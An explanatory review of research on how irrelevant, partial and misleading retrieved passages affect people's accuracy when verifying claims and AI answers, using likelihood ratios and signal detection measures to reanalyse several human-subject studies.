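# How irrelevant, partial and misleading retrieved evidence affects human fact verification

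## What a verifier needs from a retrieved passage

In fact verification, a person called the verifier decides from evidence whether a claim is true or false. Fact-checkers do this for political statements and viral posts, and ordinary readers do it for headlines, search summaries and answers from AI chatbots. Usually, a search system uses the claim as a query, ranks pieces of text from the web or an encyclopedia, and shows the verifier the top few, called retrieved passages. Some of these are about another subject, some contain only part of what the verifier needs, and some are false or one-sided, so the verifier has to judge the passages as well as the claim.

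AI developers collect human verdicts on factual accuracy in bulk, both to measure how many of a model's statements people judge accurate and to train models. Common training methods reward the answers that human raters approve, so the raters' mistakes carry over into the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, point out that developers who hand the rating over to AI systems still need human judgements to train and test those systems. In their first experiment, 475 people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, and could search the web freely. Individual verdicts matched the reference label 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote on each sentence matched it 80.6 per cent. In a later experiment, the researchers gave raters an assistant that displayed web evidence, with a warning that the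 evidence "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant", and each of these defects calls for a different response.

### One claim and five passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A verifier needs evidence for both parts of the claim.

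| Retrieved passage | Kind of evidence | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry that names Voyager 2 as the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune and lists 14 moons | Sufficient | Judge the claim true |
| A history of space missions with Voyager 2 as Neptune's only visitor and no count of moons | Partial | Accept the half about spacecraft, withhold the verdict, look for a moon count |
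| An account of Voyager 2's route past Neptune and of the planet's off-centre magnetic field | Irrelevant, on topic | Leave belief where it was and keep searching |
| A description of a temple to the Roman god Neptune | Irrelevant, off topic | Discard it |
| A textbook page from 2010 that gives Neptune 13 moons | Misleading | Check the date, discount the page, look for a current count |

The account of Voyager 2's route is close to a passage that Si and colleagues' search system returned for this claim. It covers the right planet and spacecraft and mentions two of the moons, but it answers neither question. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, use "ungermane" for text like this, which is on topic but not directly useful.

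The textbook page was accurate when it was written, because astronomers did not report a fourteenth moon until 2013. Accurate text about planned missions can also mislead. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue against the Neptune claim, it cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had already visited the planet.

Sufficiency is harder to define than the table suggests. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a paper on AI question answering, counts passages as sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question, and as insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. This test is practical because people can apply it without knowing the right answer, but an outdated page can pass it. For example, a 2010 textbook that covers both missions and moons supports a definite but wrong verdict. A verifier needs evidence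 that settles whether the claim is true. People can also disagree about whether a passage is sufficient. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), which tested automatic detectors of insufficient information, attributes its own method's poor results on two datasets to this subjectivity.

Real searches often return insufficient evidence. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sources, retrieved passages through Google and Bing, and had two annotators label each claim-passage pair. Of the 5,490 pairs, the passage supported the claim in 909, refuted it in 1,760, was insufficient in 2,730 and was not relevant in only 91. Of the insufficient passages, 685 leaned towards the claim, 557 leaned against it, 410 were contradictory and 1,078 were neutral. Many datasets put all four kinds under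 one "not enough information" label.

The figure of 91 probably understates irrelevance, since a neutral passage on the right subject may make the claim no more or less likely. The passages are also more helpful than those an ordinary search would return, because about 17 per cent were the fact-checkers' own summaries, which do not exist for a new claim. The labels record each passage's stance on the claim but not its accuracy, so they cannot show how many passages were misleading. The closest available figure is the 3.5 per cent of passages that came from sites listed as questionable, conspiracist or satirical by Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating organisation, which had no rating for about a quarter of the passages.

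### When a passage should change belief

A passage is evidence for a claim if it would turn up more readily when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(passage | claim true) / P(passage | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. A passage is irrelevant if its ratio is exactly 1, which should leave belief unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading equal the odds before reading multiplied by the ratio.

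A verifier who is undecided about the half of the claim that concerns moons starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. A search then returns an undated page that lists 13 moons for Neptune. Because old pages stay online, such a page could turn up even if Neptune had more than 13 moons. Suppose it would do so in 10 searches out of 100, compared with 40 out of 100 if Neptune had 13 or fewer. The ratio is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 0.25 to 1, so belief falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent.

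That is a reasonable response to an undated page. But suppose the verifier then finds that the page dates from 2010. Astronomers knew of 13 moons in 2010 whether or not there were more to discover, so a page from that year would be equally likely to turn up in either case. Knowing the date therefore makes the misleading passage irrelevant, returning the ratio to 1 and the verifier's belief to 50 per cent.

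A passage can be on the same topic as a claim without being evidence for it. A search system that ranks text by shared words will find something about Neptune for any claim about Neptune, true or false. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a system of this kind in an experiment on checking facts that an AI tool had extracted from articles. The system built its query from the AI's answer and always returned three paragraphs, whether the answer was right or wrong. Only the content of those paragraphs could therefore be evidence for the answer.

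Partial evidence can raise a verifier's belief in a claim, but no higher than their belief in the part it doesn't address. Suppose the verifier puts the half about spacecraft at 60 per cent and the half about moons at 50 per cent, and treats them as independent. The whole claim is then at 30 per cent. A good passage on spacecraft might raise that half to 98 per cent and the whole claim to 49 per cent. No further passage about spacecraft, however authoritative, can raise the whole claim above 50 per cent, because the half about moons is still at 50 per cent.

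A search that finds nothing can also be evidence, if a true claim would have left traces. In Si and colleagues' study, one participant checking the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times reported finding a couple of tours and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true. Suppose a search would find a count of eleven tours 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and never if it were false. A search without that count then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/1.00, and belief should drop from 50 to about 17 per cent. If the claim were instead that a band member disliked a certain hotel, a search might find a trace of it only 5 per cent of the time even if it were true. Finding nothing would then have a ratio of 0.95, and belief should drop only to about 49 per cent. So a verifier who finds nothing has to ask how thorough the search was and how well documented the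 subject is. Finding no mention in ten paragraphs chosen by a machine is weaker evidence than finding none in a full discography with tour dates.

### Measuring the passages and the verdicts

Recall measures whether the search system found the evidence. Si and colleagues used 200 claims, half of them true, for which they knew the Wikipedia sentences needed to reach a verdict. Their system returned ten paragraphs per claim. Those paragraphs contained all the necessary sentences for 81.5 per cent of claims (full recall) and at least one for 93.0 per cent (partial recall). By subtraction, 23 of the 200 claims came with only part of the evidence and 14 with none.

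Participants judged 59 per cent of the claims correctly without evidence and 73 per cent with the paragraphs. They would have reached about 91 per cent if they had used the evidence perfectly wherever it was complete and guessed at random elsewhere. Much of the error must therefore have occurred while the necessary sentences were on the screen, somewhere in almost 1,900 words of text. Recall measures only whether the evidence is accessible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, requires both that the relevant cues be accessible to a person and that the person be able to detect them.

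The simplest measure of verdicts is accuracy, the share that are right. When the task is to accept or reject AI answers, Goyal and colleagues also report two separate rates: agreement with correct answers and agreement with wrong answers, which is over-reliance. Reporting these separately matters because most test sets contain more correct answers than wrong ones. Each participant in their study saw seven correct answers and three wrong ones, so someone who agreed with all ten without reading anything would have been 70 per cent accurate.

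Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, supplies two further measures. Let H be the rate of agreement with correct answers and F the rate of agreement with wrong ones. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, written d' ("d prime"), is how well the verifier tells correct answers from wrong ones. It is 0 for a verifier who agrees with both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the verifier's general tendency to agree. It is negative when the verifier accepts answers on little evidence and positive when the verifier demands a lot.

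Two groups with the same accuracy can differ greatly in discrimination. Suppose each group checks 100 answers, 70 correct and 30 wrong.

| | Agrees with correct answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 63 of 70 (H = 0.90) | 27 of 30 (F = 0.90) | 66% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Group B | 42 of 70 (H = 0.60) | 6 of 30 (F = 0.20) | 66% | 1.10 | 0.29 |

Group A agrees with nine in ten answers, whether they are good or bad. Group B rejects many good answers but catches 24 of the 30 bad ones. Both groups have the same accuracy, so that measure alone would not show the difference between them.

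Both measures have practical limits. If a verifier agrees with every correct answer, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so seven out of seven becomes 7.5/8, or 0.94. With three wrong answers per person, F can take only four values, so d' is very rough for an individual and more reliable for a group. The formula also assumes two bell curves of equal width. Raw hit and false-alarm rates don't need that assumption, so *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats* (2011) reports them beside d', though it warns that percent correct can mislead when subjects have very different biases.

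A negative c, which indicates a bias towards "yes", is not necessarily a fault. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the criterion as the likelihood ratio above which a person responds "yes". The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common correct answers are. If 70 per cent of answers are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a verifier should agree unless the evidence favours "wrong" by more than 7 to 3. The threshold for agreeing should be higher if a false approval does more harm than a false rejection.

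The criterion can also shift without a detectable change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the conditions, but c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the design, for people who saw an AI recommendation than for people who worked alone. They therefore needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. The task was a word puzzle without retrieved passages, so the result is more relevant to measurement than to fact-checking.

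### Trust ratings and accuracy

Many studies ask people how much they trust an answer or a source without testing whether their verdicts are right. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to rely on a system, from over-reliance, which is behaviour and can result from too much trust but also from a slip or a wish to avoid responsibility. Trust can rise for reasons unrelated to the content of the evidence. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which listing sources was associated with higher confidence and less over-reliance, although participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

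Irons and colleagues measured trust, acceptance and accuracy in the same people. Each of the 162 participants checked 15 AI answers about three science articles, and about 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. The values of H, F, d' and c in the table are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

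| Evidence shown | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | Answers accepted | Accuracy | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 4.1 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 0.91 | 0.26 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 4.3 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Model explanation | 5.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The differences between groups were statistically significant for trust and acceptance but not for accuracy. The group that trusted the AI most was the worst at catching its errors. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion c for this share of correct answers would be roughly −0.4. Readers of the full article were close to that value, readers of the three paragraphs were a little too strict, and readers of the explanation were far too lenient.

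Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to accept its answers more often (a correlation of 0.57). Trust in the supporting information was almost unrelated to acceptance (0.06) and was about the same in all three groups, so a survey of that trust alone would have found no difference between them. Participants rated their trust after giving all their verdicts, so trust in the AI may have led them to accept its answers, or accepting most of the answers may have led them to conclude that the AI was reliable.

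## Passages on the right topic that do not answer the question

An irrelevant passage should not change a verifier's belief. Goyal and colleagues tested this by having people check AI answers with a useful extra passage, an on-topic but useless one, or no extra passage. With the useless passage, people rejected more correct answers than they did with no extra passage, and caught hardly any more wrong ones.

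### A question that needs two passages

In the paper's example, an AI system is asked which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. It finds a passage about the film and answers "Alicia Vikander". She did star in it, but she is Swedish, so the answer is wrong. The passage does not give her nationality, so a verifier who doesn't already know it would need a second passage, about Vikander, to catch the mistake.

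The researchers took questions of this kind from HotpotQA, a public dataset based on Wikipedia. Most of its questions need at least one fact from each of two paragraphs, according to *HotpotQA* (2018), the paper that introduced it. Crowd workers wrote each question from a pair of paragraphs (*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, 2019). Each question comes with eight "distractor" paragraphs, which the dataset's developers found with TF-IDF, a method that ranks text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

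The answers came from BERT, an early language model that answered by copying words from a passage. Goyal and colleagues kept only the questions on which BERT gave the same answer with and without the second passage. This imitates a system that relies on a shortcut or on knowledge from its training, which the person checking the answer may not have. They also kept only answers in which BERT's confidence was between 55 and 65 per cent, because answers with high confidence might not need a human check and a model could decline to answer when its confidence was very low. Of 90,447 questions, 6,212 remained.

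Every participant saw a main passage that contained the correct answer. What came with it depended on the group:

- no second passage
- a useful second passage with every question
- a second passage that was either useful or "ungermane" (on topic but not useful), chosen at random for each question
- a useful second passage with every question, plus highlights on the sentences needed for the answer

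The irrelevant passages were distractors. The researchers chose all the passages in advance instead of running a live search, so they knew which ones were useful.

Of 100 people recruited online, 96 finished, and the researchers excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each of the remaining 95 checked ten AI answers, seven correct and three wrong. They agreed or disagreed with each answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers told them in the instructions that the AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

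### Verdicts without the second passage

With only the main passage, participants agreed with 89 per cent of correct answers and 61 per cent of wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent even without the passage they supposedly needed.

Part of the reason may be that some questions did not need two passages. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), a version of BERT that used single paragraphs scored 67 out of 100 on HotpotQA, close to the best systems of the time. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* reports that HotpotQA's training questions, from which Goyal and colleagues drew theirs, also include easy ones that need only one step. Keeping only the questions on which the second passage made no difference to BERT may have made such questions more common.

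Goyal and colleagues see the high rate of agreement as a sign of unwarranted trust. One participant said that some questions concerned two games while the article covered only one, but that they chose "certain" anyway because the AI was usually right. Agreeing made some sense, because participants had no "can't tell" option, and anyone who cannot check an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be correct does best to agree with it. Participants in this group were 73 per cent accurate, barely better than if they had agreed every time. They could express doubt only through their confidence ratings, which for wrong verdicts averaged 3.37 in one of the paper's comparisons and 3.55 in another, slightly above the neutral value of 3.

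### What a useful passage added

When every question came with a useful second passage, agreement with wrong answers fell from 61 to 47 per cent, while agreement with correct answers stayed almost the same, at 88 per cent. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Each person saw only three wrong answers, so even a large improvement in catching errors has a small effect on accuracy.

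Participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers when the screen showed evidence against those answers. They may not have read closely, since the median time for the whole study, including the tutorial and the final survey, was about nine minutes. Mistakes in the dataset may also have lowered accuracy. For example, one question is about a song in a 1965 film with Jon Voight. The useful passage is about *Midnight Cowboy*, a 1969 film based on a 1965 novel, so a careful reader could reject the AI's correct answer because the date doesn't match.

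Useful passages also made participants more confident, both when they were right (from 4.05 to 4.49) and when they were wrong (from 3.55 to 3.89). Goyal and colleagues call both increases significant, but the p-values they report, 0.08 and 0.03, are above the threshold of 0.01 that they set to allow for multiple tests. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Satisfaction with the system averaged 2.91 out of 5 with useful passages and 3.13 without a second passage, which was not a significant difference.

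### What an ungermane passage changed

The mixed group tests the effect of useless passages most directly, because the same people saw both kinds of passage. The table shows how often people agreed with correct answers (H) and wrong answers (F), along with their accuracy. Discrimination (d') and the criterion (c) are calculated from the published group averages.

| Second passage | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
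|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| Useful, with every question | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.25 | −0.55 |
| Useful, in the mixed group | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.40 | −0.78 |
| Ungermane, in the mixed group | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.45 |

Suppose people check 100 answers, 70 correct and 30 wrong. At these rates, with no second passage, they would reject about 8 correct answers and accept 18 wrong ones. With a useful passage, as in the mixed group, they would reject 5 and accept 16. With a passage that does not answer the question, they would reject 18 and accept 18. Compared with having no second passage, they would reject ten more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones.

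The values of d' and c show that people became both worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones and less willing to agree. This combination hurts accuracy when most answers are correct. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion for someone with a d' of 0.39 is about −2.2, which means accepting nearly everything. Participants achieved an accuracy of 0.65, but accepting every answer would have given 0.70.

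Participants seem to have noticed that something was missing. They were less confident with ungermane passages, averaging 3.67 when they were right and 3.16 when they were wrong, than with useful passages, where the same group averaged 4.12 and 3.70. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it is easier to identify and perhaps discard an ungermane passage than to spot an error in the AI's reasoning. But if participants had just discarded the passage, they should have scored about 73 per cent, as people with no second passage did.

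When the passages were useful, the mixed group had almost the same accuracy as the group that saw only useful passages (p = 0.98), and rates of agreement were similar, according to an appendix to the paper. Only confidence in correct verdicts was significantly lower in the mixed group, at 4.12 compared with 4.44.

### Why people rejected correct answers

Passages that were on topic but did not answer the question did not raise people's agreement with either correct or wrong answers. Agreement with both would have risen if people had treated any on-topic passage as support because it made the answer look researched.

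People might instead take a useless passage as a sign that the search had failed and become suspicious of the answer. That would explain why agreement with correct answers fell from 89 to 74 per cent, but agreement with wrong answers should then have fallen too, and it barely changed. However, if the four groups were about the same size, the 60 per cent figure for wrong answers rests on only about 36 verdicts. Its standard error is 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a real drop.

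Another possible explanation is that the distractors often describe something that resembles the right answer, because they share words with the question. In one of the five examples the paper prints, the question is "Love stars which Taiwanese actress and model?" The AI correctly answers Shu Qi. The main passage describes her as a Taiwanese actress and model but doesn't mention the film, while the useful passage lists her in the film's cast. The distractor is about Lorene Ren, another Taiwanese actress and model, so a verifier who sees it has a second candidate and no way to choose between the two.

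When the AI is wrong, a distractor may instead be about the AI's answer. In another example, the question is which actor from the sitcom *Blackadder* played Captain Darling. The AI answers Rowan Atkinson, but Tim McInnerny played the role. The distractor is a biography of Atkinson that lists his title role in the series. A careful reader might doubt the answer because Captain Darling is not the title role, but a hurried reader would see Atkinson and *Blackadder* together and agree with the AI.

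People may have rejected more correct answers, without catching more wrong ones, because the distractors often offered alternatives to correct answers and apparent support for wrong ones. Goyal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and five examples cannot show how common either pattern was. A few of the examples could reasonably shift belief a little, which suggests that some passages were not strictly irrelevant. The dilution effect, in which useless details tend to weaken the conclusions people draw from useful ones, may also have contributed.

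### Highlights did not help

The highlights tested whether people failed to use the evidence because it took too much effort to find. They marked the sentences that HotpotQA identifies as essential to the answer, in both the main passage and the useful second passage. Participants with highlights agreed with 46 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47 per cent for those who had the same passages without highlights. Confidence in wrong verdicts was also almost the same (3.86 with highlights and 3.89 without).

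Participants had only two short passages to read, so finding the right sentence was probably not the main difficulty. They still had to combine two facts and compare the result with the AI's answer, and highlights don't do that for them. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Given the standard errors, the true change in agreement with wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from a 15-point drop to a 13-point rise.

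Highlights can also do harm if they come from the AI whose answer is being checked. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places where their answers used those facts. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes each to judge whether such answers were right, drawing on a pool in which half were wrong. Students who saw the highlights were about a quarter faster and recognised 84.5 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 78.8 per cent without highlights. But they recognised only 54.8 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2 per cent without highlights. These averages imply that the highlights made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d' fell from about 1.4 to 1.1) and more willing to accept answers (c fell from about −0.1 to −0.4).

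Goyal and colleagues' highlights marked the evidence for the true answer regardless of the AI's answer, but they had no measurable benefit.

### How often a search has to find something useful

In *Background explanations*, a page of guidance for designers, Microsoft presents Goyal and colleagues' useful second passages as a way to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. The results from the mixed group give a rough idea of when adding second passages would backfire.

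Let g be the share of questions for which the search finds a useful second passage, and suppose it returns an ungermane one for the rest. Adding the passages breaks even when accuracy equals the 0.73 that people reached without them:

0.78g + 0.65(1 − g) = 0.73

The solution is g = 0.08/0.13, or about 62 per cent. Below that share, people would do better with no second passage. In the mixed group the share was about half, which gives an expected accuracy of 71.5 per cent, slightly lower than with no second passage. In the web searches that Hagström and colleagues labelled, 49 per cent of passages supported or refuted the claim, which would also be too few if these figures carried over to claims of that kind.

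The break-even share of 62 per cent is a rough estimate. Changing any one of the three accuracies by its standard error gives a result between 44 and 89 per cent. The estimate also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, because almost all the damage from passages that do not answer the question comes from people rejecting correct answers. Calculated from the agreement rates, the break-even share is about 66 per cent if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and about 38 per cent if accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

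### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison between useful and ungermane passages is the most reliable because the same people saw both in random order. Accuracy was 13 points higher with useful passages (p = 0.01).

The comparison with no second passage is weaker because it involves different people. Agreement with correct answers was 15 points lower with ungermane passages, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Accuracy was 8 points lower, or 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance. The difference in d' (0.95 versus 0.39) is similarly uncertain, with standard errors of roughly 0.2 and 0.3. No group saw only ungermane passages, and the useful passages that people in the mixed group saw on other questions may have made the ungermane ones look worse.

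A second appendix to the paper makes a stronger claim, that people do "much worse" with an ungermane passage than with none (65 per cent accuracy against 78). The 78 per cent conflicts with the 73 per cent in the main text, and the confidence ratings listed for people without a second passage (4.44 and 3.92) match those the other appendix lists for people with useful ones. The researchers may have used the group with useful passages by mistake, in which case the comparison shows only that ungermane passages are worse than useful ones.

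BERT also differs greatly from current AI systems, which write long answers and often cite several sources. Goyal and colleagues did not expect their findings to apply directly to long answers. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer system, but later studies offer partial comparisons.

In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, which used answers from a 2025 language model, participants with three retrieved paragraphs accepted significantly fewer answers than were correct. They accepted fewer list or summary answers than readers of the full article did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on short answers, such as a study's location. The researchers speculate that people prefer to reject an answer when the paragraphs are not enough to check it fully. This fits the rejection of correct answers in Goyal and colleagues' mixed group. However, the participants in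 Irons and colleagues' experiment also accepted fewer wrong answers, and the researchers did not separate useful paragraphs from useless ones.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to AI answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. The researchers presumed that junk sources or broken links would not have this benefit. The mixed group's results suggest that useless passages can do harm.

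That harm may be smaller when people can look elsewhere. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters could search the web themselves. On the 280 sentences about which the AI assistant was least sure, a list of search results made no significant difference to their accuracy. Adding quotes that the assistant had selected from web pages raised accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. These raters did not see the assistant's verdict. The quotes helped when that verdict was right (79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 without help) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0 compared with 61.5), although the researchers caution that the quotes may have been sound even in those cases.

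In a later round, the raters had more practice and were more accurate without help, and the quotes no longer made a significant difference. Practice could similarly raise the break-even share. If people reached 76 per cent accuracy without a second passage and the other two accuracies stayed the same, a search would have to find a useful passage for about 85 per cent of questions to break even.

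## Search results that lack part of the evidence

Goyal and colleagues chose their passages in advance and knew which ones were useful. With a live search, nobody knows beforehand whether the results will be useful, and the search can find one fact that a verdict depends on but miss another. This happened for some of the claims in Si and colleagues' experiment, so their results give some idea of what people do with partial evidence.

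The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset for which crowd workers wrote claims from Wikipedia and tried to fool the people who would later check them. The researchers used only claims that needed at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. They recruited 80 people online and put 16 in each of five conditions:

- the claim alone
- the claim with ten Wikipedia paragraphs
- the claim with a short explanation by ChatGPT, including its verdict
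- the claim with two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
- the claim with both the ten paragraphs and the single explanation

Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For 37 of the 200 claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one necessary sentence.

### Accuracy when the search missed something

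In all four conditions with evidence, people were less accurate on the 37 claims for which the search had missed some or all of the evidence. The drop was large for people who had the paragraphs, whether or not they also had an explanation. People who saw only the claims had no such drop. Si and colleagues did not separate the claims with partial evidence from the claims with none.

ChatGPT also did worse on these claims. Its single explanations gave the right verdict for 80.4 per cent of claims with complete evidence (131 of 163) and 67.6 per cent of claims with incomplete evidence (25 of 37). The difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be chance, but a real difference would be unsurprising because ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that people saw. One failed search could therefore mislead both the model and the reader. Someone who reads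 the paragraphs and then the explanation may think they have two sources, but the explanation mostly repeats the paragraphs. ChatGPT could add only what it knew from training, and without the paragraphs it was right on 59.5 per cent of the claims.

The overall results put a rough limit on how much damage the missing evidence did. Let a be people's accuracy with complete evidence and b their accuracy without it. For the group with paragraphs alone, which was 73 per cent accurate overall:

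0.73 = 0.815a + 0.185b

If people with incomplete evidence were no more accurate than people with no evidence (59 per cent), then people with complete evidence were about 76 per cent accurate. If people with incomplete evidence did no better than a coin toss (50 per cent), the figure for complete evidence is about 78 per cent. A perfect search would therefore have raised overall accuracy only from 73 per cent to between about 76 and 78 per cent, assuming that the 37 claims would then have been as easy as the rest.

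Some of those errors may also come from partial evidence, because many people probably skimmed the paragraphs that the search found or left some closed. The screen showed only the first paragraph in full, and people had to click to open each of the other nine. They spent about two and a half minutes on each claim, but reading all ten paragraphs would take more than seven minutes at an ordinary 250 words a minute.

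Si and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts of people who had the paragraphs and a correct explanation. In 38.1 per cent of these cases, people said they had misinterpreted the evidence. In another 28.6 per cent, they said they did not have enough evidence and had to guess.

### Whether harder claims explain the drop

Si and colleagues did not randomly assign claims to good and bad searches, so the drop in accuracy may have another cause. A claim that depends on many facts is harder both to search for and to judge. If a system finds each necessary sentence 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will find all the evidence for 81 per cent of claims that need two sentences, but for only 66 per cent of claims that need four. People judging a claim that needs four sentences also have more facts to combine, and might do worse even if the search found all the evidence.

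The people who saw only the claims were no less accurate on the 37 claims, so those claims were not harder to guess. The same group did find some claims harder than others, as it was 61 per cent accurate where ChatGPT's explanation was right and 49 per cent where it was wrong. This check is only partial, because a claim can be easy to guess and still be hard to verify from text. It is also imprecise, because only about 59 of each group's 320 verdicts would have concerned the 37 claims, which gives a standard error of more than 6 percentage points.

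Another problem with the comparison is that it may understate the effect of missing evidence. Si and colleagues counted a search as incomplete if it missed any of the sentences listed as necessary, but the remaining text is sometimes enough to judge the claim. One of their false claims says that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees, guided them to four World Series titles and ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranks fifth, so a passage that gives his rank is enough to reject the whole claim, even if the search finds nothing about the titles. If the passage confirms the titles but omits the rank, the reader can't tell whether the claim is true. Partial evidence can therefore refute a claim with several parts but can never confirm one, and some of the 37 claims may have come with all the evidence a careful reader needed.

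A better test would start with complete evidence and remove a necessary passage for randomly chosen participants. Goyal and colleagues' experiment came close to this and found no significant difference in accuracy between people given one passage and people given both. Goyal and colleagues used AI answers and Si and colleagues used adversarial claims, which are too different to compare the results directly. Neither experiment shows how large the effect of a missing passage is.

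### Having to answer "true" or "false"

Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment had to answer "true" or "false", with no "cannot tell" option. Someone who gave a claim a 49 per cent chance of being true and someone who gave it a 2 per cent chance would both have answered "false", and could have expressed the difference only in their confidence ratings.

Si and colleagues converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People with evidence averaged above 0.6 even when their verdicts were wrong, which is slightly on the confident side of neutral (about 3.4 on the original scale). Confidence was lower among people who saw only the claims, and higher among people with paragraphs than among people with explanations alone. The researchers did not report confidence separately for claims with missing evidence, so the ratings show that people were too sure of their errors in general,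 but not whether they noticed that evidence was missing.

The participant who accepted the claim about the Bee Gees' eleven tours did notice that some evidence was missing. They could have chosen "false", which fitted the search results better, so the lack of a third option doesn't explain their choice. They also had an explanation from ChatGPT, which listed nine tours by name and said that the evidence did not support the claim. They may have assumed that a claim is true until something contradicts it, or that a famous band must have toured often, but neither assumption appears in their comment.

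ChatGPT ended its explanation in this case by saying that, from the evidence provided, "it cannot be concluded" that the band went on tour eleven times. This is close to "cannot tell", but the researchers counted it as correct because the claim is false. If the band had gone on eleven tours and the search had missed two of them, the same cautious reasoning would have counted as an error. When a test allows only two answers, whether such caution counts as correct depends on whether the claim is true.

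### Adding a "not enough information" label

Many datasets for automated fact-checking include a label for claims that the evidence can't settle, and the people who label them provide most of the available data on how humans judge whether evidence is sufficient. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators label 185,445 claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". Other workers had written the claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators who chose "supported" or "refuted" also had to select the sentences that justified their choice. Under the guidelines, they had to ask whether those sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe that the claim was true or false.

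The researchers measured agreement by having five people label each of 7,506 claims. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. FEVER's annotators reached 0.68. In the training data, about 55 per cent of claims are supported, 20 per cent are refuted and 25 per cent lack enough information. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 40 per cent of the time. If the 7,506 claims had similar proportions, two annotators agreed on about 81 per cent of them.

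Some of the disagreement comes from how much doubt annotators will accept in a verdict. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. The researchers advised "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own world knowledge. Many people would call the claim refuted, and the sentence does make it much less likely. Two annotators could both read the sentence correctly and still disagree, since one who asks for strong reason to disbelieve the claim could fairly choose "refuted", while one who asks for proof could not.

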